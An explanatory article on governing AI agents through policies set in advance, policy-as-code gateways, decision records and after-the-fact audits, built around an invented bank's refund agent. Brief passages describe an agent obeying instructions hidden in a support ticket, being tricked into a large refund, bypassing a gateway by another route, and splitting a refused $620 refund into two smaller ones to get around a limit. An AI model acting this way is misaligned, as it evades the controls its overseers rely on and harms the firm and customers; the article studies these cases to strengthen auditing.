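# Policies set in advance and checks after the fact: accountability for autonomous agents

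## What policies, controls and decision records are

Organisations that let software make decisions for them usually set rules before it acts and check afterwards what it did. Banks governed clerks this way long before they had computers. The approach also suits programs that follow fixed instructions, because anyone who wants to know why such a program paid a claim can read the instructions. It suits AI agents less well, because they work out what to do as they go. Even with a sound rule and a careful check, an organisation may not know what an agent was relying on when it made a choice. A newer kind of document, the decision record, addresses this by capturing the basis of a choice while the agent is still working.

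For example, a bank might have an agent that handles disputed card payments. The agent is allowed to refund a customer up to $500 on its own, and larger refunds go to a member of staff.

### Agents and runs

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its own actions and calling software tools. The bank's agent, for instance, receives a complaint about goods that never arrived, looks up the merchant's delivery record and then issues a refund. The description in COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) is much the same: agents coordinate and perform multi-step tasks with little human input. (COSO is a private-sector body, sponsored by American accounting and auditing associations, that publishes a framework for internal control.)

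Unlike older automation, an agent chooses its actions. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, point out that a reader of an ordinary program's code can list every call it will ever make. With an agent, a model picks the action during the work and fills in the details, such as which card to credit and how much. Permission to use a refund tool therefore does little to limit the amount or the recipient, which are usually what a bank cares about.

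A *run* is one execution of an agent on one task, from instruction to final result: everything the bank's agent does about one customer's complaint, between opening the case and closing it. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, model a run as a sequence of steps s₁, …, sₙ, where each step has five parts:

sᵢ = (typeᵢ, inᵢ, outᵢ, tᵢ, ctxᵢ)

Each step in an agent's run consists of the type of action, its input, its output, a timestamp, and the surrounding context, such as whether somebody had approved it. The record of the run is defined separately. Each entry in the record captures only part of one or more steps, so much of a run can go unrecorded. For example, a log might show that the agent queried a database but omit both the query and the answer.

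### Rules and checks, before and after

A *policy* is a rule, set before the run, on what an agent may, must or must not do. An example is "refund disputed card payments up to $500, and send anything larger to a person". GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the manual that the US Congress's audit office writes for federal agencies, distinguishes a policy, which is a statement of what managers expect, from a procedure, which is an action that carries it out.

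Engineers use the term *policy-as-code* for a policy written so that software can evaluate it and return a verdict, such as permit or deny. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and governing company agents, uses three verdicts. A control point outside the model sorts each proposed action into authorised, needs approval or denied, and the log keeps both the proposal and the verdict in every case. At the bank, a proposed refund of $620 would need approval.

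An *internal control* (here just "control") is any procedure a firm uses to keep its operations within its rules and its records accurate, such as the bank's monthly comparison of its refund ledger with the card network's statement. COSO's standard definition, quoted in a Center for Audit Quality (2019) guide to financial reporting, is broad. It describes internal control as a process that the board, managers and staff all carry out to give "reasonable assurance" that an organisation meets its objectives in operations, reporting and compliance. A handbook cover note from the OCC (2001), the regulator of US national banks, is similarly broad and includes systems, policies, procedures and processes. The assurance is only "reasonable" because even a well-built system can fail. GAO's list of possible causes includes poor judgement, human error, collusion, and managers who override the controls.

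People who build agent software often use the word "control" more narrowly. Oswal and Cadeddu count an authorisation as a control only if it comes before the effect; otherwise they call it a report. Accountants would disagree, and GAO counts a check after the event as a control, though it adds that the check's effectiveness depends on how promptly the problem is corrected. The disagreement is mostly about wording, but it can cause trouble, because a bank with "controls over refunds" may have software that blocks a payment or a spreadsheet that someone checks once a month.

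People tend to merge two distinctions here. The first is between a rule, which states what should happen, and a check, which compares something with a rule or with another record. The second is about timing. A *preventive control* can stop an action before it takes effect, as when the payment system holds the $620 refund. An *after-the-fact control*, which auditors call a detective control, is a check made once the action has taken effect. GAO treats timing as the main difference between the two, and it lists data matching as an example of both. Comparing an applicant's details with a database is a preventive control if the agency does it before paying and a detective control if it does it afterward.

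Many checks happen before a payment is made, so rules and checks can't be told apart by timing alone. They are easy to confuse with "before" and "after" because a rule has to exist before the conduct it governs, which makes checks seem to belong afterward.

| | Rule or check | When it operates | At the invented bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Rule | In force before any run; stops nothing by itself | A page in the manual: no refund above $500 without a person |
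| Spending limit enforced by software | Check that applies a rule | During the run, before the refund takes effect | The payment system compares each amount with $500 and holds the larger ones |
| Month-end reconciliation | Check | After the refund takes effect | Staff match the refund ledger against the card network's statement |
| Audit | Check | After, often months after | An auditor samples refunds and tests whether the limit and the reconciliation worked |

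The audit differs slightly from the other entries in the table because GAO does not count external auditors' work as part of an organisation's internal control, even when managers adopt the auditors' recommendations. Management remains responsible for the controls.

Actual arrangements combine rules, checks before an action and checks after it. COSO describes an agent that reconciles accounts and posts a match by itself only when its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the match triggers no policy exception. Other matches wait in a queue for a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and staff then sample the postings that follow to check their accuracy.

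Requiring a check "before the action" can also be too vague, because the facts may change between the check and the action. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurer whose agent needs a senior reviewer's consent only for payouts of $5,000 or more. The agent approves a claim for $4,800, but before the claim is paid, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200. A payment that relies on the old approval would now break the rule. The paper therefore separates an approval, which is a recorded decision by a person or an authorised agent, from an allowance, which is the controlling software's permission to proceed. The allowance lapses as soon as any fact behind the approval changes, and the software checks for a valid allowance immediately before paying.

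### Traces, decision states and decision records

A *trace* is a log of an agent's steps, such as messages and tool calls, in order: complaint opened at 10:02, merchant lookup called at 10:03, refund issued at 10:04. It provides evidence that no policy or settings file can, because, as Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only the record of a run shows what it did. They also ask who writes each record, since its reliability depends on who could have changed it. For example, the agent's own software may write the trace, while a separate payment system writes the refund ledger.

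The *decision state* is everything an agent's choice depended on when it was made: inputs, retrieved documents, tool results, memory, intermediate reasoning, model version and settings. For a refund, it would include the customer's complaint, the result of the merchant lookup, and the version of the model that processed them. This state exists whether or not anyone keeps a copy. A trace overlaps with the decision state but differs from it because, as Nian and colleagues remark, a trace shows what each step did and leaves the reader to infer what the step relied on.

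A model's intermediate reasoning, the text it writes while working through a problem, is part of the decision state because later steps may draw on it. It is much weaker evidence of why the agent acted. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of AI trading agents, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat an agent's stated reasoning and confidence as claims for a reviewer to test. They also say a reviewer should be able to reconstruct a single decision from a firm's records alone, including the inputs, retrieved context, tool calls, output and any human intervention.

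A *decision record* is a stored account of one choice that preserves the relevant part of its decision state. For a refund, that could be a single file containing the merchant's reply exactly as the agent received it, the rule in force, the model version and the amount. These records have no standard name yet. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes "decision journals" that hold the context, reasoning traces, policy conditions, input sources and resulting actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines an "evidence record", one per decision, which includes the policy clauses behind the verdict, links to the records of the parent agent and downstream tools, and a cryptographic seal that makes alteration detectable. Bhadane and colleagues' "decision read set" is the closest to the idea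 of a decision state. It contains every input a decision used, each with its observed value and version.

Like some of the others, that last proposal records the decision of the controller, the deterministic software that rules on what the agent proposes. The controller's read set explains why it let a payment through, but not why the agent proposed the payment. A firm could therefore hold a perfect record of the controller's decision without knowing much about the agent's.

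*Brain API* (2026), which describes a system for governing agents by policy, gives some idea of what a fuller record adds to an ordinary log of permit-or-deny verdicts. It compares the two by checking whether each contains the answers to six questions an auditor might ask. The system's decision records contained answers to all six, while the ordinary log contained answers to two. The log could not show which alternatives the system had passed over, which capability it had picked from among several, or whether the decision could be reproduced. To reproduce a decision, the auditor takes the top-ranked candidate that passed the policy and compares it with the one the system chose. The system's designers chose most of the criteria for the comparison themselves, so the scores deserve some caution, though the reproduction test is harder to dispute. That test is convenient for the auditor because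 it needs none of the original inputs, but for the same reason it can confirm only that the choice followed from the ranking, not that the information behind the ranking was true.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Accountability* is the ability to determine whether an action complied with the rules and who answers for it. The bank has it if it can establish whether a particular refund was within policy and name the manager responsible. A system has *auditability* if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for accountability. *Auditing* is the work of examining that evidence. The distinction comes from Nian and colleagues, and it is useful because auditability and auditing can each exist without the other. A bank might never audit an agent that is thoroughly auditable, or it might hire auditors to examine a system that has left no evidence.

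Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, and they set out five conditions an audit needs to reach a defensible verdict. An auditable system is not necessarily accountable, because good evidence only makes it possible to assign responsibility, and somebody still has to do so. Zhao and colleagues treat legal responsibility as a separate judgement that a verdict on the records does not settle.

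There is less agreement on how much evidence is enough. Nian and colleagues focus on the actions a policy bears on, such as a tool call, a database query or an approval, and expressly not on every internal state of the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies its principle of auditability to an agent's decisions as well as its actions, and calls for developers to log the plans the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. That influence is hard to record because a logger can copy a retrieved document, but somebody has to work out how the document affected the choice.

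### Two refunds

At the invented bank, two customers each dispute a payment of $450 for goods that they say never came.

In run A the agent looks up the merchant, the merchant confirms non-delivery, and the agent refunds $450.

In run B the merchant lookup times out and returns an empty result. The agent reads the empty result as confirmation of non-delivery and refunds $450.

Both refunds are under $500, so the software limit allows them. The bank posts both correctly, and at the end of the month its ledger matches the card network's statement. The second customer may well have had a right to the money, but nothing in run B established whether they did. Someone would therefore need evidence beyond the limit check and the ledger to tell the two runs apart.

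## What a policy set in advance fixes and what it leaves open

The $500 limit lets both refunds through because it depends only on the amount. To stop run B in advance, the bank would need a policy that also depends on other facts. Policies range in precision from sentences in a manual to programs that can check what the agent has already done or attach a duty to a permission.

### Written policies and access permissions

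Whoever applies a written policy has to interpret some of it. Most people would read "up to $500" as including exactly $500, but that detail is easy to lose when the policy is turned into code. *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, states a requirement that refunds be "$500 or less" and then gives code that permits only amounts below 500, so the code doesn't permit a refund of exactly $500 even though the requirement does.

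A firm can also put the written policy into the agent's prompt, the instructions the model receives with its task. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that this makes violations less likely but cannot prevent one. An agent told never to email customer data without approval will usually comply. If it doesn't, perhaps because someone has hidden contrary instructions in a support ticket, the email still goes out.

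Access permissions prevent actions. Under role-based access, the bank gives the refund tool to agents in a "refunds" role, and an agent outside that role can't issue a refund of any size. Attribute-based access depends on properties of the requester or the resource, such as a department or a confidentiality label. In both cases, permissions usually don't depend on what the agent did earlier. An agent that may read the customer database and send email can therefore leak the database, because reading it usually doesn't affect the agent's permission to send email.

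### How software evaluates a policy

Policy-as-code can also depend on the details of a request. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a commercial service of this kind. The policies sit outside the agent's own code, in a language called Cedar, and a gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against them. The bank's limit would look roughly like this:

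```
permit (principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
        action == Action::"issue_refund",
        resource == Gateway::"card-payments")
when { context.input.amount <= 500 };
```

The first three lines identify who may ask, for what action, and through which gateway. The last adds a condition on the amount. Suppose the agent in run A now proposes its $450 refund:

1. The model produces a tool call: refund $450 to this customer's card.
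2. The gateway intercepts the call before the refund tool receives it, and turns it into a request that names the agent, the action, the gateway and the amount.
3. The policy engine compares the request with the policies. The one above applies, because all its conditions hold.
4. The engine allows the call if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. Otherwise it denies the call.
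5. The gateway forwards the call to the refund tool or refuses it.

A $620 refund would fail at step 4 because no permit applies to it. Cedar returns only allow or deny, so the bank would need another way to send the case to a member of staff.

The model plays no part after step 1. If someone tricks the agent into requesting $5,000, the engine will still compare that amount with the $500 limit. AWS specifies that the protection covers only tool traffic that passes through the gateway, so an agent with another route to the payment system would bypass it.

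*Decision Logs*, part of the documentation for the open-source policy engine Open Policy Agent, describes what a log of such evaluations contains. Each entry has an identifier for the decision, the version of the engine, the revision of the policies in force, the input, the result, the requester's address and a timestamp. For the refund in run A, the input would include the amount of $450 and the result would be "true". An auditor could run the same revision on the same input and expect the same result. The entry for the refund in run B would differ only in details such as the customer, the identifiers and the time.

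These logs can have gaps. Operators may remove sensitive fields, and the entry then lists which fields they removed. They may also configure the engine to drop whole classes of entry, and the engine discards entries that arrive faster than a configured limit. A missing entry therefore doesn't prove that the agent never made a request. If a policy consults an outside service during evaluation, the log can store the service's response so that somebody can replay the decision later, but the engine leaves the response out when the entry is too large.

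### Policies that depend on the path

InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Cedar gives the same request the same answer whatever happened before it. That makes its decisions easy to audit, but many rules that firms want concern the order of events. For example, an agent that reads a customer file and then emails an outside address may have leaked the file, even though each action is harmless on its own.

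Kaptein and colleagues give a general form for policies that can catch this. They call the sequence of steps in a run its *path*. A policy, numbered j, is then a function of four things:

πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent, together with registered details such as its purpose and owner. Pᵢ is the path up to step i. The proposed next step, s\*, has a type and an input but no output yet. Σ is the *shared governance state*, a ledger of relevant facts about all the firm's agents. The function returns the probability that the proposed step would violate the policy, which is 0 or 1 for most practical policies.

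The shared state matters when no single path contains the violation. Suppose a customer complains twice about one purchase, and two of the bank's agents each refund $450. Each agent's path looks fine on its own, and the duplicate would be visible only in a shared ledger.

Ordinary access control is a special case of the function that returns 0 if the type of step is on the agent's list of allowed actions and 1 if it isn't, ignoring the path, the input and the shared state. A prompt changes what the agent is likely to propose but doesn't evaluate any proposal, so it is not a case of the function.

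To combine several policies, the engine calculates the chance that a step violates at least one of them:

v = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − πⱼ)

If one policy returns 0.3 and another 0.2, v is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.44. The firm chooses the thresholds at which a step goes ahead, pauses (for a person's approval, say) or ends the run. The formula assumes that violations of different policies are independent, which is doubtful when two policies concern the same email. The scores are also hard to justify as probabilities. Kyvvu, the company where Kaptein and Khan work, treats them as measures of severity in its product because nobody yet has enough labelled runs to calibrate them. Neither problem matters for policies that return only 0 or 1, since the formula then amounts to intervening whenever a step violates any policy.

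Kaptein and colleagues also require a policy to be deterministic, meaning that the same four inputs must always give the same score. Otherwise an auditor could not recompute a verdict from the record. Their examples show how much an engine can determine before a run starts.

| Policy | What it depends on | When the engine can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's definition matches its registered version | Agent | Before the run |
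| The agent has a documented purpose, risk class and owner | Agent | Before the run |
| The agent works only in permitted hours | Agent and the clock | Before the run |
| A privacy check precedes any access to personal data | Path, proposed step | At each step |
| A person's approval precedes any external action | Agent, path, proposed step | At each step |
| Limits on sending data out depend on how sensitive it is | Path, proposed step, shared state | At each step |
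| No agent combines data from both sides of an information barrier | All four | At each step |
| The run stays under a maximum number of steps | Path | At each step |

The entry for permitted hours is questionable, because an agent that starts a run at 4:55 may still be making payments at 5:10. A bank that cared about the closing time would also have to check the clock during the run. An engine can settle only policies about the agent in advance. It can't settle those about the customer, the money or the evidence until the agent proposes a step.

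AWS added path-dependent rules to its service in 2026 through Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose conditions can refer to earlier tool calls and their results. The engine must keep a history to check these conditions, and evaluation can slow down as the history grows. Cedar's automated reasoning tools can prove things about a whole set of policies, for instance that no request for more than $500 will ever pass. According to InfoQ, AWS made Dogwood a separate language because those tools do not work on conditions about the past.

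### Three rules for the refund

The bank could try three rules on its two runs. The *limit rule* permits refunds up to $500. The *lookup rule* also requires a merchant lookup before the refund. The *confirmation rule* adds that the lookup must confirm non-delivery.

| Rule | What the engine needs to know | Run A (merchant confirms) | Run B (empty result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit rule | The proposed amount | Permits | Permits |
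| Lookup rule | The amount, and whether a lookup appears in the path | Permits | Permits |
| Confirmation rule | The amount, and what the lookup returned | Permits | Denies |

The lookup rule looks like a safeguard against careless refunds, but the agent in run B did perform a lookup. Only the confirmation rule separates the runs, because only that rule depends on the output of an earlier step. A simplified version in Dogwood would be:

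```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 500 }
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h Action::"merchant_lookup"::response{
    input.order: context.input.order,
    output.nonDelivery: true } };
```

Production systems support rules of this sort. One example in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale of shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares was granted within the past hour. Another allows a transfer only to an account that an earlier balance lookup returned.

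The details of the confirmation rule are easy to get wrong. Without the line that matches the order numbers, a confirmation for one customer's parcel would unlock a refund for another's if the agent handled both in one session. The rule also needs the lookup tool to return a true-or-false field. If merchants reply in free text, someone or something has to decide whether "our courier has no record of a signature" is a confirmation before the rule can apply. AWS also caps the window for any such condition at 24 hours, so a reply that arrives on Monday can't support a refund on Wednesday unless the agent repeats the lookup.

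A rule that limits a running total can fail when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ recounts AWS's example of a $5,000 cap and three simultaneous transfers of $2,000. If the policy adds up completed transfers, all three pass, because the total is still zero when the engine checks each one. Changing one word in the policy so that it adds up requests makes the engine deny the third. Totals also reset with each new session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier, so a bank could not rely on this kind of rule alone to cap what one customer receives in a month.

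### Duties, exceptions and authority creep

All these policies decide whether an action may happen, but some of a bank's rules are about what must happen next. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a richer policy language based on deontic logic, the logic of permission and duty. To the permissions and prohibitions that Cedar also has, it adds *obligations*, which arise because the engine permitted an action, and *dispensations*, which release an agent from an obligation. Separate priority rules determine which policy prevails when two conflict.

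In their financial example, one policy prohibits a payments agent from making high-value payments by itself. Another permits such a payment if the agent presents an approval from the treasury authority named in the policy, and a priority rule puts this permission above the prohibition. The permission carries an obligation to file a currency transaction report with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, within 15 days. A dispensation waives the report for customers exempt by law.

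Joshi and colleagues say that mainstream engines mostly can't express policies like these. That seems too strong for the exception. A Cedar author could write "unless treasury has approved" into the prohibition and get the same verdict, although the order of priority would no longer be a separate object to inspect and govern. Their claim is more convincing for obligations, which Cedar has no construct for. Dogwood doesn't support them yet either, though AWS's roadmap includes conditions about what must eventually happen.

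An obligation is also weaker than a prohibition, because the engine can stop a forbidden payment but can't make the agent file a report. In Joshi and colleagues' prototype, the software registers the duty with a deadline, notifies the agent, and alerts somebody if the deadline passes. Only a later check can establish whether anyone carried out the duty that the policy set in advance.

The prototype's log records which rule matched, whose credentials the agent presented and a fingerprint of the policies in force. Unlike Open Policy Agent's log, it stores the names of the request's attributes without their values. For a refund, it would record that the request had an amount, but not that the amount was $450. Joshi and colleagues accept that fully reproducing a decision would require more.

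They also want to prevent what they call *authority creep*, drawing on an April 2026 article by R. Saxena about AI agents in financial services. A firm introduces an agent as decision support, with a person confirming each action. Staff gradually relax the confirmations and raise the thresholds. Eventually the agent has the powers of a high-risk system, while the firm still governs it as a cautious pilot. In Saxena's words, "no one made a bad decision; no one made the decision at all". The product team owns the model, engineering owns the infrastructure and compliance owns the policy, but none of them can establish who authorised a payment when a customer later challenges it.

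Joshi and colleagues' remedy is to make the threshold part of the policy, so that raising it becomes a recorded change that somebody has to authorise. The idea is sound, but their example doesn't quite achieve it, because the policy refers to a "high-value transaction" without giving a dollar figure. Other software labels each payment as high-value or not before the engine evaluates it, and anybody who can edit that software can change the threshold without touching the policy. The firm would have to govern the labelling as strictly as the rule. Even then, the record would show only that someone approved each increase. Ten small, authorised increases could still add up to a level of autonomy that nobody would have approved as a single change.

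### When an exact rule pays for itself

Writing an exact policy takes work that isn't always worthwhile. Lawyers have long faced the same choice, which Kaplow (1992) analysed in terms of cost in *Rules Versus Standards*. In his usage, a *rule* gets its content before people act, and a *standard* afterwards, when an adjudicator decides what it required. "Refund up to $500 if the merchant confirms non-delivery" is a rule, while "Refund when the evidence is adequate" is a standard, because someone still has to decide what counts as adequate.

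Rules usually cost more to create than standards but less to apply, both for the people who must follow them and for whoever judges compliance later. The better choice therefore depends heavily on the number of cases. Suppose the bank would spend $20,000 on drafting and testing an exact refund rule, or $2,000 on agreeing a standard. If each dispute then costs 10 cents to decide under the rule and $6.10 under the standard, the rule saves $6 per dispute and recovers its extra $18,000 after 3,000 disputes. A large bank might see that many in a week. For a kind of dispute that comes up twice a year, the bank would do better to state a standard and leave the details to a person.

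Kaplow adds that people can find out what a rule requires more easily than what a standard requires, so they are more likely to comply with it. This matters especially for a gateway, which can block an action only if the policy is already definite when the agent proposes it, because a gateway can't compare a figure like $450 with a term like "adequate".

A language model could roughly make that comparison. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* proposes fixed rules for explicit restrictions and a model's assessment for ambiguous cases. Using a model would make standards much cheaper to apply. If a model could judge a dispute for 30 cents, the bank's exact rule would need 90,000 disputes to pay for itself instead of 3,000. But a model may judge the same evidence differently on different days, and then an auditor can't recompute the verdict. For that reason,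 Kaptein and colleagues do not count a model's judgement as a policy. They treat the call to the judging model as another step in the path, which the actual policies must govern.

Cost is also separate from crudeness, although people often complain of both together. The $500 limit is crude because it sends a well-documented $620 refund to a member of staff but lets run B through. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how detailed a legal command is from when it gets its detail. A standard can be applied simply, and a rule can be as detailed as its author likes, so its author can refine one that is too crude.

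### Whether finer rules could cover every case

One could object that policies need not leave anything important open. The confirmation rule caught run B, so perhaps the limit rule failed only because it was not specific enough, and a bank that kept refining its rules would eventually have a rule for every case.

Denial by default makes the objection stronger than it first appears. If the agent tries something nobody thought of, such as closing the customer's account, no permit applies and the engine refuses. The bank therefore only has to list the good actions, without foreseeing every bad one. If the list is incomplete, the engine will refuse some actions unnecessarily.

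But the refund in run B was on the list, and it met every condition in the limit rule and the lookup rule. It was unsafe because the result was empty, and neither rule had a condition about results. Denial by default protects the bank against unforeseen actions, but not against a permitted action taken in circumstances that the policy's author didn't anticipate.

The confirmation rule has the same weakness. A merchant might confirm that one item in an order of five was not delivered, and the agent might refund all five. The merchant's system might return "not delivered" for every parcel still in transit. The bank could write a rule for each of these cases, but only after somebody had thought of it.

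Better classification helps a policy cover new cases, up to a point. In Joshi and colleagues' system, a policy on health records automatically covers any new type of record that somebody has classed as a health record, so whoever writes the policy needn't list every type. But a person still has to class the new type correctly, and a category helps only with cases that share its defining features.

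If 20 yes-or-no facts could bear on a refund, they combine in 1,048,576 ways. One condition can cover many combinations, so the bank wouldn't need a rule for each, but it would need to know which of the 20 facts matter, and a run may depend on a twenty-first. Adding rules could also block a step that no single policy would have stopped. Under Kaptein and colleagues' formula, ten policies that each return only 0.1 give a combined score of about 0.65. By Kaplow's reasoning, the rarest cases are also the least worth writing a rule for, unless a single mistake would be very costly.

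Firms can test a new policy before they enforce it. AWS's service has a mode that logs what a policy would have decided without acting on it, and Kaptein and colleagues recommend testing each new policy this way on a representative sample of runs. These tests help firms find rules that are too strict, because the log lists the legitimate refunds that the rules would have blocked. They are less useful for finding what a rule has missed, because a mistaken refund is logged as allowed, like any other. The bank would most likely write its confirmation rule after a merchant had complained about a refund like the one in run B.

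## What a check after the fact can establish

A merchant's complaint is an unreliable way to find a mistaken refund, because the merchant has to notice the mistake and bother to write. Banks therefore check finished work routinely. The checks differ mainly in what they compare the work with, and this determines which mistakes they can find.

### The main checks

| Check | What it takes as input | What it can conclude | The refund in run B |
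|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | Two records of the same payments, such as the refund ledger and the card network's statement | The records agree, or they differ at particular entries | Passes |
| Sample review | A selection of case files | How often the selected cases broke a rule, and an estimate for the rest | Depends on what the file contains |
| Surveillance | Data on every refund, such as its time, amount and merchant | A pattern is unusual enough to investigate | Passes, unless many similar refunds cluster together |
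| Outcome testing | Decisions, and facts that emerged later | How often the decisions turned out right | Passes if the goods really never came |
| Full audit | Policies, controls and records for a whole period | Whether the controls worked and the refunds complied | Depends on the records |

An auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, according to *AS 2315*, the sampling standard from the PCAOB, which oversees audits of US public companies. To find refunds that never reached the ledger, the bank's staff would have to start from the card network's statement and look for each payment in the ledger.

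Surveillance works best on mistakes that happen close together. If the merchant lookup failed for one afternoon and the agent paid every complaint that came in, the jump in refunds might stand out, but it probably wouldn't if the same number of timeouts were spread over a month.

Outcome testing might compare each refund with the courier's delivery scan when it arrives. Suppose the agent issued 100 refunds after its lookups timed out, and 80 of those customers were telling the truth. The test can find at most 20 mistakes. It counts the other 80 refunds as successes, although the agent had no better grounds for them. A bank needs to know how often its refunds are right, but an agent that guesses well can score highly until the mix of customers changes.

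A full audit can use all these checks and also examine the policy itself and how staff handle exceptions. It costs the most and usually comes last.

### How much a sample can reveal

Suppose the agent issues 10,000 refunds in a month, and 1% of them rest on a timed-out lookup. A reviewer picks *n* refunds at random. Each pick has a 99% chance of missing the faulty ones, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

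P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

For a sample of 100, this is about 63%. To reach 95%, the reviewer needs about 300. (The formula lets the reviewer pick the same refund twice, which makes hardly any difference with 10,000 to choose from.)

Finding one faulty refund doesn't identify the other 99, but it may lead the bank to look for them if its records let it search for empty lookups. A sample also offers little protection to any particular customer or merchant, since the refund in run B has only a 3% chance of being among the 300.

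Auditors often use samples to put a limit on an error rate. In a PCAOB example, an auditor who can tolerate a 5% rate of departures from a control finds none in a sample of 60, and may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would be clean less than 5% of the time. At the bank's 1% rate, it would be clean about 55% of the time. The auditor's conclusion would then be correct, but the bank would still have paid out $45,000 on 100 unsupported refunds of $450 each.

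These calculations assume that the reviewer recognises a faulty refund. If the case file shows only the amount and the posting, the reviewer passes the refund in run B. Let *d* be the chance that a reviewer who examines a faulty refund recognises the fault. The formula becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.01*d*)ⁿ

If *d* is one half, a sample of 300 leads to a discovery about 78% of the time instead of 95%. If *d* is zero, the chance of a discovery is zero for any sample size, even all 10,000.

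An auditor can examine every transaction and still miss an error, either because the procedure doesn't suit the purpose or because the auditor overlooks something in a document. The PCAOB calls this *nonsampling risk*. A larger sample reduces only the risk that comes from sampling.

PCAOB also says that an auditor who can't examine an item selected to test a control should ordinarily count it as a departure from the control. If the bank's procedure requires the merchant's reply to be on file, and run B's file has no reply, the refund fails the test. This strict rule gives firms a good reason to keep their documents, but it has no effect on documents the procedure doesn't require.

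### What a defensible verdict requires

Nian and colleagues, in *Auditable Agents*, work out what a record must contain by starting from the auditor's verdict. A defensible verdict has five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it happened, ν is the finding on whether it complied with a stated policy, r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is whatever protects the record from alteration. Each part depends on one condition, and the paper gives two metrics for each condition.

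| Condition | The auditor's question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | *Action coverage rate*: the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. *Record fidelity*: the average share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | *Lifecycle phase coverage*: the share of the run's phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record reveals. *Gap burden*: the total length of the missing phases, in steps or time |
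| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether it complied? | *Structural policy decidability rate*: the share of policies that the record can settle. *Audit detection latency*: the time from a violation until the record can reveal it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | *Attribution completeness*: the share of actions whose whole chain of responsibility is recoverable. *Attribution chain depth*: the average number of links recovered |
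| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | *Integrity strength*: a scale from 0 to 3. *Verification cost*: the time it takes to verify the whole record |

On the integrity scale, level 0 is a record that anyone with access can change unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, a cryptographic fingerprint links each entry to the one before, so changing an entry breaks the later links. Level 3 adds digital signatures, which let an outsider verify the record without relying on the system that produced it.

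A record can score well on some of these metrics and still be of little use. Suppose the bank's log of run B has an entry for the lookup and one for the refund, and four fields matter for each: the tool, its input, its output and the time. The log has everything except the lookup's output. Its action coverage rate is 100%, and its record fidelity is the average of 3/4 and 4/4, or 87.5%. But the lookup's output is the only field that would have distinguished run B from run A.

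An auditor may need to know the context of an action as well as the action itself. Suppose the agent proposes a $620 refund, the gateway refuses it, and the agent then issues one refund of $450 and another of $170. A log of completed refunds would contain only two unremarkable payments, so the auditor needs a record of the refused attempt to recognise that the agent got around the limit. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult for their coverage metric, because when a log contains no refused attempt, there may have been none or the log may have omitted it. They suggest that systems may need to mark explicitly when each phase begins and ends.

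A run counts as auditable if seven of the ten metrics meet thresholds the firm has chosen. The other three (detection latency, chain depth and verification cost) describe how quick, detailed or expensive an audit is but don't determine whether it is possible. The paper gives no method for choosing the thresholds, and its authors have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system. For now, the five questions are probably more useful to a firm than the scores.

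### Comply, violate or undecidable

When an auditor compares a record with a policy, the framework allows three verdicts: *comply*, *violate* and *undecidable*, written ⊥. The third is for cases in which the record lacks something that the policy depends on. Nian and colleagues state the condition as a proposition. Let Fπ be the set of fields that policy π requires, and let Sπ be the steps of the run that could supply them (there must be at least one). Let F̂(sᵢ; L) be the fields about step sᵢ that an auditor can recover from record L. Then:

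if some f ∈ Fπ is missing from F̂(sᵢ; L) for every sᵢ ∈ Sπ, then π(L) = ⊥

The proof is short. For the auditor to decide the policy, each field in Fπ must come from at least one of the relevant steps. If none of those steps supplies f, the combined fields don't include it, so the auditor can't decide. The paper calls this "not a deep result", but it matters in practice because a firm can log millions of events and still be unable to check a whole class of policies if its log format leaves out one field.

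For example, an auditor using the bank's log without lookup outputs can establish that the refund in run B complied with the limit rule and the lookup rule. The confirmation rule is undecidable without the output, so the decidability rate is two out of three. Run A gets the same verdicts. The auditor therefore can't tell whether either refund was good or bad, and the same applies to every other refund that month.

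The proposition is stricter than it needs to be. If the agent had paid $620, the amount alone would have broken the confirmation rule, whatever the merchant replied. A sensible auditor would return "violate", even though one of the policy's required fields was missing. The result is more defensible if Fπ means the fields required to settle the particular case.

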